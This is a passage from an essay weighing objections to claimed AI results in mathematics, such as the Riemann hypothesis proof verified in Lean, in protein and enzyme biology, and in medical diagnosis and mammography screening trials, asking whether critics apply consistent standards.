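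Another OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had made a similar claim. In *Erdosgate*, Marcus quotes Bubeck's later explanation that he was excited about tools for navigating existing knowledge, not about AI discovering results on its own. Marcus thought people had believed what they wanted to. Observers were right to lower their ratings here. Weil's words had set the standard, and a person who found the same papers in a library would get no credit for solving the problems. The search was still useful. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao saw this kind of work as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, because relevant papers are often scattered and use inconsistent terms.

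Some later claims were better documented. In December 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from an unexpected area of algebraic geometry. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes how he labelled every paragraph of the resulting paper as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts. The paper was still awaiting peer review at the time.

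The first AI result to impress many leading mathematicians came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unnamed internal model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points, among a given number on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed he knew essentially the best arrangement, but the model found a better one. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, whom OpenAI had asked for comments, wrote that no previous AI proof had come close to the same standard. Daniel Litt, who helped OpenAI verify the proof, called it the only interesting result that AI had so far produced autonomously.

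The writer Erik Hoel collected these reactions in *But Dumbo could already fly?* (The Intrinsic Perspective) and objected that OpenAI had no control experiment. The mathematician Xiao Ma had got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to produce the same disproof. Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and had it pursue one of them. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. Hoel wasn't satisfied, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much searching or prompting its own result had taken.

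### Navier–Stokes and the autumn releases

Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem with 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. It concerns whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. According to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, OpenAI's result is that the equations can break down under certain conditions, with the speed of the flow growing without limit in a finite time.

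Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof but had learnt little from it. Some of the anger concerned OpenAI's conduct. The newsletter Understanding AI mentions allegations that the company had bullied Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at its competitor Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on a rival proof. If the allegations are true, they are a good reason to think less of OpenAI, but they don't affect whether the proof is correct or was hard to find.

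Alpöge and Buckmaster published their own result on 20 November, which Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. According to Hindustan Times, their 79-page paper claims that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force. The newspaper reported in late November that the team had not yet released a numerical certificate the proof depends on, and that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the formal statement matched the real problem.

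OpenAI's mass release of 6 October, which some mathematicians call "The Drop", came between these two announcements. Reports of its size differ because they count different things. The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts, Understanding AI counted 706 significant results, and Leech and colleagues worked from 372 open problems. There are more manuscripts than problems partly because some problems have more than one manuscript. The gap between 722 and 706 is harder to explain, but the lower count could exclude papers that were merged, withdrawn or thought insignificant. The number of problems is the better measure of progress, since a second paper on the same question adds little.

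Two OpenAI manuscripts claimed limits on where the zeros of the zeta function can lie. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, as Norton (2026) explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*. One manuscript claimed only that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and the other claimed a weaker limit of 11/12. Headlines about a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" made it easy to miss that both claims are weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. On 22 October, the mathematician Alexander Dunn said he believed the 11/12 paper was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. If the full hypothesis is true, both limits must hold, but this does not make either of OpenAI's proofs valid.

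On Monday 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, whatever method is used. Four days later, *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal, still said that AI "may" have shown it to be wrong. The two companies' matching claims are some evidence that the hypothesis is false, but an outside check would be stronger evidence.

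### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge also posted a four-page note saying he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The claimed proof also covered the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Mathematicians had good reason to be sceptical at first, because claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

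They could check this claim unusually fast. In Lean, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from a few logical axioms. But a proof that passes can still mislead in at least three ways. The code might trick the software into accepting a falsehood, prove the wrong theorem, or assume something that nobody has proved. Violeta Hernández distinguished the first two in a December 2025 discussion preserved in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025).

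The second danger was small here because other people had already written the formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, more than a year before anyone had a proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's version, not an easier one. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also found that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms.

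To guard against tricks and software bugs, the checkers used several kernels written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another. The checkers also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could do no harm. Two of the programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

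On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified that "both the statement and the proof" of the Riemann Hypothesis were correct, in a declaration quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times later wrote that no outsider had yet confirmed the statement, but this was already out of date for the Riemann proof.

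The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), so the lack of a prize does not indicate doubt about the proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that nobody had documented a serious error by the start of December. It also reports that the organisation Axiom Math had claimed an extension to further functions, but this relies on three outside results that checkers still have to compare with the published theorems.

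### Masullo's rival proof

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo aimed to prove the hypothesis for a larger family of functions than Alpöge's. His former doctoral supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, had been commenting on the draft for months, and the two had planned to work on it for another year. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Conrad feared that staying silent would entrench the belief that human creativity needs AI.

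About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the proof with the help of AI models. He said he was not vouching even for its strategy. Masullo had left himself a note on page 522 to state and prove the main theorems. Conrad had called the draft credible and free of major gaps, according to a New York Times report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes at length. But Masullo himself said the draft was "in no way" fit for submission.

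If Masullo can repair his proof, mathematicians may learn more from it than from Alpöge's code, because Masullo can explain the proof. For now, it is unfinished and gives little reason to believe the hypothesis. Anyone who considers the AI proof unconfirmed until a journal publishes it should be much more doubtful about Masullo's draft.

### Objections that better results removed

Some objections to early results were sound but do not apply to later ones. Nobody could call the unit distance disproof a literature search, because people had tried to solve the problem and failed. Tao pointed out that many Erdős problems had never been seriously studied, but the Riemann hypothesis had been. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that one could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That objection does not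 apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the challenge people had most often named in advance.

A critic could still say that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Alpöge himself wrote that it "should be easy" and that the difficulty reflects badly on how mathematicians have set up the subject. Many experts had also spent little time working on it directly because they didn't see how to approach it. But almost nobody would have accepted this reason before AI solved the problem. If the only evidence that a problem was easy is that AI solved it, the critic could say the same about any problem AI solves, so the reason fails the test of separating the hypotheses.

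Hoel kept his earlier standard when he objected to the unit distance result. He had regarded new scientific or mathematical knowledge as the highest bar for AI, and he agreed that the disproof met it. But he questioned whether it showed that OpenAI's new model was much better than its old one. Ma's experiment is relevant because if both models can find the disproof, finding it is little evidence of a large gap between them.

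But anyone who uses Ma's result to lower their rating of the new model must also raise their rating of the older one. If a product anyone could buy was able to do original mathematics, AI was further along in May than most people had realised. Ma's model also deserves less credit because its task was easier. It had a hint to look for a disproof, whereas Erdős's authority may have led people to look for a proof that he was right.

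Hoel also named something that would change his mind. He asked why many more problems weren't being solved if existing models were so close to making such discoveries. By October, hundreds had been solved. He had described his own essay as "ridiculous human cope". That was too harsh on his argument about controls, but his argument from the lack of further results held for less than five months.

### Failure rates and undisclosed procedures

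In August, before the October release, Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI reported its successes without its failures. The objection still holds, though its strength depends on the claim. Suppose a company announces 300 solved problems. If it tried 400, its system can solve most problems of that kind, but if it tried 40,000, the system can solve very few, and it may be hard to predict which. The number of attempts distinguishes these cases. A company can answer the objection by publishing the full list of problems it attempted.

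Marcus's objection that failures go unreported is a good reason for caution about AI's general ability in mathematics, but not a reason to rate a particular proof lower. Mathematicians rarely publish their failures either, and nobody thinks less of a theorem because its author failed to prove ten others. Those failures matter when we want to predict what someone will do next, which is why an employer looks at a candidate's whole record.

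Unreported failures would also matter less for the Riemann proof. Even if Anthropic had tried all seven Millennium Problems and failed at most of them, solving this one would be extraordinary. The cost and the method remain unclear. Alpöge's announcement did not say which version of Claude he had used, and later reports mention only an internal one. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Luke Sernau, an Anthropic researcher who led later work to shorten the proof, said he could not reveal much about how he did it. OpenAI said that its work on the zeta function had departed from its standard procedure. Without such details, outsiders cannot tell how easily anyone could repeat these successes.

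A related objection, which no result in mathematics can answer, is that success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. Hoel suggested in May that AI might take over only the fields where a computer can search for or verify answers. Understanding AI made a similar point after the Riemann proof, imagining models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. AI systems can use Lean to reject thousands of flawed arguments, but medicine has nothing like it. The objection passes all four tests if the person making it names a task that would count and that can't be checked automatically.

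### Human groundwork and credit

Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) lists "Did AI really solve these problems on its own?" among the questions mathematicians immediately began to discuss. People who answer no may mean either of two things.

They may mean that AI built on human work. Techniques that Dunn had developed with Maksym Radziwiłł contributed to the zeta function papers, for example. But every mathematician builds on other people's work, and we do not usually deny them credit for a theorem because of it, so this is not a good reason to rate the AI results lower. In the Riemann case, some of the groundwork may have come from another company's AI. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline starts with a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

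They may also mean that a person steered the AI, which is a better reason to divide the credit. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the setting where the same approach might work in full. He says that Claude then "far outpaced" him, producing steps in areas where he was not an expert. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared them to a very skilful jockey on a really fast horse. This objection treats people and machines alike, because we would also ask which of two human authors had the main idea. Alpöge's role also affects what we should expect from AI, because a system that needs his guidance is less widely useful than one that needs no guidance.

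The evidence about who did what comes largely from Alpöge. He works for Anthropic, which went public that same week and benefits if Claude looks impressive. But he was giving away credit for what might be the most famous proof of the century, which people seldom do lightly. Saved transcripts like Schmitt's would be stronger evidence than inferences from his motives.

Judged on autonomy, the unit distance disproof should be more impressive than the Riemann proof, because OpenAI's model reportedly worked alone. A critic who dismissed the disproof as too minor and the Riemann proof as too collaborative would need to show that they held both standards before seeing the results.

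### Proofs that nobody yet understands

The most common complaint about the Riemann proof was that it explained nothing. Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. James Maynard of Oxford, who had been 98 or 99 per cent sure that the proof was correct, found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. Most mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and they wanted a proof to show why.

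This standard is much older than the result. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes a 1994 essay in which William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they enable people "to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. He applied the same standard after the proof, when he said "We've learned almost nothing mathematically" and compared the method to strip-mining.

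The complaint is also consistent with how mathematicians have judged human work. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and many of their colleagues objected that nobody could follow the proof. But the complaint justifies a lower rating only of what people have gained so far, not of AI's ability, because finding a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no easier when nobody understands the result. In October Tao had said that such a proof needed something beyond current AI. He can consistently remain disappointed with the mathematics while raising his estimate of what machines can do.

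People who make this complaint have said what would answer it, and some of that may now be becoming available. On 25 November Sernau and his colleagues, working with Claude, published a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines of code and a more readable one with about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz describes it as an unexpected link between the primes, elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties conflict because a whole number divisible by a million is either zero or at least a million in size.

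That sounds like the kind of new connection Tao had asked for. It is too early to be sure, because the two longest expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, relied heavily on AI, and no independent person had fully reviewed them. If mathematicians confirm that the ideas are new and useful elsewhere, those who rated the proof low for lack of insight should raise their rating. Maynard has in effect agreed to do so, saying that the proof could rank among the highest achievements in mathematics once people understand it.

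Alpöge's decision to publish before he understood the whole argument drew a separate complaint from Conrad, who called it "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge using Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. In Calegari's account, Alpöge had found the right book and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual way. This disagreement is about professional conduct, and the two men could settle it either way without changing their views of how significant the proof is.

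Alpöge made the reception worse by writing that his attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Commentators repeated the figure as evidence of how incomprehensible the proof was. On 23 November he said it had been a joke and apologised, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. Anyone who had rated the proof lower because of the figure should have reconsidered then.

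### No practical use

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says that the recent breakthroughs, including those in theoretical computer science, currently "don't matter for your life at all." That description is largely right. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, and mathematicians had already proved many results by assuming it was true.

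Lack of immediate use does badly on the tests as a reason to call the proof minor. Mathematicians had never said the Riemann hypothesis was important for its immediate uses, and the Clay Institute did not make usefulness a condition of its prize. The objection would apply equally to most of the greatest human proofs. It also isn't evidence about how capable AI is, since a useless theorem can be as hard to prove as a useful one. Aaronson thinks uses for the October results may follow once people understand the ideas, so their practical value may depend partly on explaining the proofs. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that a proof people understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

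Someone whose standard was always practical benefit can reasonably remain unimpressed, but the case is different for someone who expected to be amazed. In *Riemann's Hypothesis Has Probably Just Been Proven. So Why, As A Mathematician, Don't I Care?*, Katie Spalding compares solving the problem to the discovery of penicillin and the first ascent of Everest, and writes that she "always thought it would feel more monumental than this". This comes close to an admission of discounting. But she was recalling her expectation after the event, and she could find the proof anticlimactic and still judge it as important as ever.

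## Case records: laboratory science and medicine

A computer can check a formal proof, but finding out whether an enzyme edits genes or a drug keeps people alive requires an experiment, which may take years. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* draws the same contrast and calls verification in the life sciences "more complex and expensive".

In that work, Claude designed binders, proteins meant to stick to a chosen target, and outside companies tested them in the laboratory. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports successful designs for 14 of 15 targets. In one set-up, 26.7 per cent of one model's designs worked and 22.6 per cent of another's, so about three in four failed. These figures give successes as a share of attempts, which Marcus found missing in mathematics.

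A molecule that binds its target may still be toxic, or the target may turn out not to matter for the disease. So anyone who rates such a result in its first week is partly predicting how later experiments will turn out. If those experiments fail, the rating should fall, and lowering it doesn't mean the standard has changed. But a critic can misuse this reasoning by asking for one more experiment every time the last one succeeds.

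### AlphaFold

Protein structure prediction comes closer than any other part of biology to having a proof checker. In a contest called CASP, held every two years since 1994, teams predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Laboratories have already worked out these shapes but not yet published them, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of a protein's amino acids that a prediction puts in the right place. John Moult, one of the contest's founders, considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

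DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a median score of just under 60 on the hardest proteins. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. Moult said the problem was "in some sense" solved. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, used a prediction to work out, within half an hour, a structure that his laboratory had failed to solve for a decade.

The structural biologist Stephen Curry responded with a blog post called *No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding* (2020). He argued, among other things, that drug designers often need more exact atomic positions than AlphaFold provided. Other critics said that AlphaFold predicted the final shape without explaining how a protein folds into it.

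That second objection rests on an old distinction. In *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On* (2012), Ken Dill and Justin MacCallum divided the subject into three questions: which physical forces make a sequence take its shape, how proteins fold so quickly, and whether a computer can predict the shape. AlphaFold answered most of the third. A critic who said in 2020 that folding remained unexplained could therefore have been applying the same standard as before, and headlines that said folding had been explained were wrong.

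AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are not less significant because they don't explain how proteins fold. Max Perutz and John Kendrew won a Nobel Prize in 1962 for measuring the structures of proteins, and they didn't explain folding either. A critic who accepts their achievement but rejects AlphaFold's for lacking an explanation is holding AlphaFold to a stricter standard.

The complaint about AlphaFold's accuracy has held up better. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared its predictions with experimental data and found that even the most confident ones had about twice the error of good laboratory structures. About a tenth of these had errors that made the affected parts useless for detailed work such as drug design. The team called the predictions "valuable hypotheses", which speed up experiments but don't replace them.

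In October 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. By then more than two million people had used their model, AlphaFold 2. Its reputation had grown with the evidence of its usefulness, so observers don't always discount AI results over time. The prize is much weaker evidence about general AI, because AlphaFold does only one kind of task.

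### An enzyme system with two discoverers

By September 2026 some critics were saying that a newer result fell short of the standard set by AlphaFold. The result concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system, recognisable by its repeated DNA, that researchers adapted to edit genes.

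About 950 copies of Claude searched for 21 hours through more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that they narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One copy noticed a repeating pattern next to an enzyme, counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions of it.

The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), describes a family of systems in giant viruses that infect bacteria. Each system has an enzyme, a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. When one of these viruses infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the row produces separate pieces of RNA.

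The enzyme was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had described it, and the stretch of DNA beside it, in a virus called MarsHill. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats, connect them with the partner gene and propose that the three parts form a family. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless wrote of "a molecular machine that we suspect could represent a new gene editing mechanism". The wording is hedged, but shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. In the same article, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Salon's *AI hype promises miracles.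 That's as risky as doomsday talk* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Dimitri Perrin, who said that the system resembles CRISPR in its architecture but that no evidence shows it works the same way.

Japanese researchers noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987. Experiments showed what they were for about twenty years later, and the editing tool came in 2012. A biologist who called the repeats a curiosity in 1987 was judging fairly, by the ordinary standard of what was known at the time. Anthropic's comparison with CRISPR relies on a rare success, since many other odd patterns in DNA never became famous.

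According to Salon, Michael Le Page of *New Scientist* wrote that Claude's work "isn't even close" to AlphaFold's league. That is a fair reply to talk of a new CRISPR, but it would be a poor reason to call the find worthless, since very little biology done by humans is in that league either.

The dispute over originality began a few days after the announcement. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a *New York Times* report carried by The Irish Times, reported that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude and said the new finding matched its own. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a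 year before the announcement, using the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says Claude located by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. In mid-October, Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) quoted him as saying that the two projects had found the same genes in the same viruses, and that experts had prepared the data Claude analysed. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

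If the two groups worked independently, Mestre's claim makes the biological finding more credible, because two teams saw the same pattern. Nor does it weaken the evidence of Claude's ability, since scientists often reach the same result separately and we don't usually conclude that the second group found it easy. But if Claude had learnt about the system from Mestre's drafts, the finding would be almost no evidence that Claude can make discoveries.

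Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Their session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and finding the repeats, and they traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is consistent with a real search, but a model that had picked up a hint in training might also look in the right place and find the same repeats. Repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre began uploading his drafts would be more informative.

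"Autonomous" describes how Claude noticed the pattern much better than it describes the whole project. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that the lead author, Peter Yoon, came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with that background chose the kind of enzyme to look for and tested the result. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still saw "a real shift", because Claude had to judge for itself what was interesting.

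### The ladder of medical evidence

Medicine has an established order for deciding how much a new test or treatment matters. Researchers test an AI system for medical advice first on written cases, then in simulated consultations, and then with ordinary people using it. They next run prospective trials, which enrol patients and follow them forward in time, and finally gather evidence about the system's effects on health. Drugs go through a similar sequence, with small trials that mainly test safety and larger ones that test whether patients benefit.

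This order is much older than modern AI, and it exists because success at one level often doesn't carry over to the next. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. So it is normal to ask for evidence from the next level. Asking for that evidence is different from claiming that its absence means a system never achieved the previous level.

### Microsoft's written cases

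In June 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The diagnostician, a person or a program, started with a short description and had to ask questions and order tests, each at a price. A separate AI model held the case file and revealed only what the diagnostician requested.

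Microsoft's system made a language model play a panel of doctors with different roles, such as proposing diagnoses or challenging them. It reached the right diagnosis in about 80 per cent of cases, with tests costing about $2,400 on average. Twenty-one British and American doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 20 per cent and spent about $3,000. The doctors worked on the 56 most recent cases, which Microsoft had held back because models might have seen older ones in training.

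Critics complained that Microsoft had barred the doctors from using search engines, reference works or AI tools. The company wanted to stop them looking up the published answers, but doctors look things up in their ordinary work. The doctors tested were also generalists. A leading journal had chosen the cases for their difficulty, and generalists would normally have referred them to a specialist.

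The complaint is sound, because the language model had effectively read a library during training while the doctors were not allowed to use one. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a Google study by Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2025), gives some idea of how much this restriction matters. In it, 20 clinicians were given 302 cases from the same journal series. Their lists of ten possible diagnoses included the right one 36 per cent of the time without help and 44 per cent with search and other standard resources. The figure for Google's model alone was 59 per cent. The tasks in the two studies differed, but the result suggests that fairer conditions would have narrowed the gap Microsoft found without closing it.

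The restriction also doesn't affect the system's own score of 80 per cent, so a critic who rejects the claim that AI is four times as good as doctors still has to accept that it solved most of these cases. Microsoft announced the work under the heading "The Path to Medical Superintelligence", although the test included only patients whose diseases merited publication. It couldn't show how often the system would needlessly alarm the many people who visit a clinic with nothing seriously wrong.

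### Simulated consultations

Google's medical chatbot AMIE had to get information out of a patient, which is harder than reading a case file. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tao Tu and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in 159 scenarios. Each actor held one typed consultation with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order. The researchers did not tell the actors, or the specialists who marked the conversations, which was which. This matters because some people rate medical advice differently when they believe AI wrote it.

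AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. The specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures and the actors on 25 of 26, including some measures of empathy. Tu and colleagues warned that the doctors were not used to consulting by typed chat. AMIE could write long, polite replies in seconds, and a busy doctor who types tersely may still be warm in person.

It was therefore reasonable to ask for a study with patients who were actually ill. Dismissing the result as an exam pass would have been unreasonable, because AMIE had conducted whole consultations, which critics of exam-style tests had been asking for.

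Peter Brodeur and colleagues (2026) then ran a feasibility study at a leading American medical centre. A hundred adults talked to AMIE in the days before an urgent care appointment, while a human supervisor watched for danger. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. Blinded assessors rated its lists about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

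The study had only 100 patients and no control group, so it could easily have missed a rare but serious error. It does remove the objection that AMIE works only with actors. It also showed that the doctors' plans were more practical, which is useful to know because a written case seldom tests whether a plan suits a particular patient and clinic.

### When ordinary people use a chatbot

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford found a much larger gap between levels in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

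The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

The transcripts suggest this happened because users often left out important details and the chatbots often didn't ask for them. Even when a chatbot mentioned the right condition, the user might not pick it out from the other suggestions. The researchers also replaced the human users with AI models pretending to be patients. These simulated users did considerably better than the real people, and their results poorly predicted which conversations would go wrong.

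This is the best evidence that asking for a higher level can be sound. Anyone who had used the models' own scores to predict how often the public would name the condition correctly would have been wrong by about 60 percentage points. But the models scored 94.9 per cent on their own, so people who read the study as proof that chatbots know little medicine are mistaken.

An enthusiast can reply that these models were from 2024 and that newer ones ask better questions. That may well be true, but the same could be said of every disappointing study of AI, since the models are always old by the time it is published. The reply becomes useful once somebody repeats the experiment with a newer model. Critics also need newer results, because a failure by GPT-4o is weak evidence about a system released two years later.

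The Oxford results are compatible with AMIE's. Google designed AMIE to lead a consultation by asking questions, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide what to tell a general chatbot. If that explains the difference, a good part of the problem is how the conversation works, which developers can change. The Oxford participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them better or worse.

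### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest trial of AI in medicine, Sweden's MASAI, tested AI support for reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). It randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the standard practice in much of Europe, where two radiologists read each mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, commercial software scored each woman's images in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

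In the earlier results, radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers, 29 per cent more than the 262 found in the control group, and did 44 per cent less screen reading. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that false positives did not increase.

Sceptics could still ask whether the additional cancers were dangerous. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them exposes women to needless treatment. The researchers had therefore planned to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment. If AI support catches dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

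In January 2026, Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Centre and her colleagues published the count of interval cancers in *The Lancet*, as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). "Non-inferior" means that the trial ruled out a result worse than a limit set in advance, here a rate 20 per cent higher than without AI.

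Several reports turned this into a stronger claim. AusDoc ran a headline saying that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12 per cent, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* included the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases". The two rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers in groups of about 53,000 women each. If AI support made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of at least 11 cancers, in either direction, in about four out of ten such trials.

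*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) also reports a 16 per cent lower rate of invasive interval cancers, and AusDoc reports 21 per cent fewer large tumours. These figures are encouraging but rest on even fewer cases. Gommers was more cautious than the headline writers, and AJMC quotes her as saying that the results "potentially justify" using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

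The trial supports that conclusion well. A 44 per cent cut in screen reading is a large saving if patients are no worse off. A critic who says that AI has proved nothing because interval cancers did not clearly fall has misread the trial's aim.

It is still partly unclear how many of the extra cancers were harmless. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the interval afterwards. Many of the others might have been found at the next screening round, two years later, and some might never have caused trouble. Comparing the two groups at later rounds would help to separate these explanations, so it is reasonable to ask for those results.

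Some people will go further and ask whether AI support reduces deaths from breast cancer, the outcome patients care about most. Answering that would take a huge trial and a decade or more. Clinics replaced film mammograms with digital ones mainly on evidence about accuracy, without waiting for a mortality trial. Anyone who refuses AI support until such a trial is complete should explain why it needs stronger evidence than digital mammograms did.

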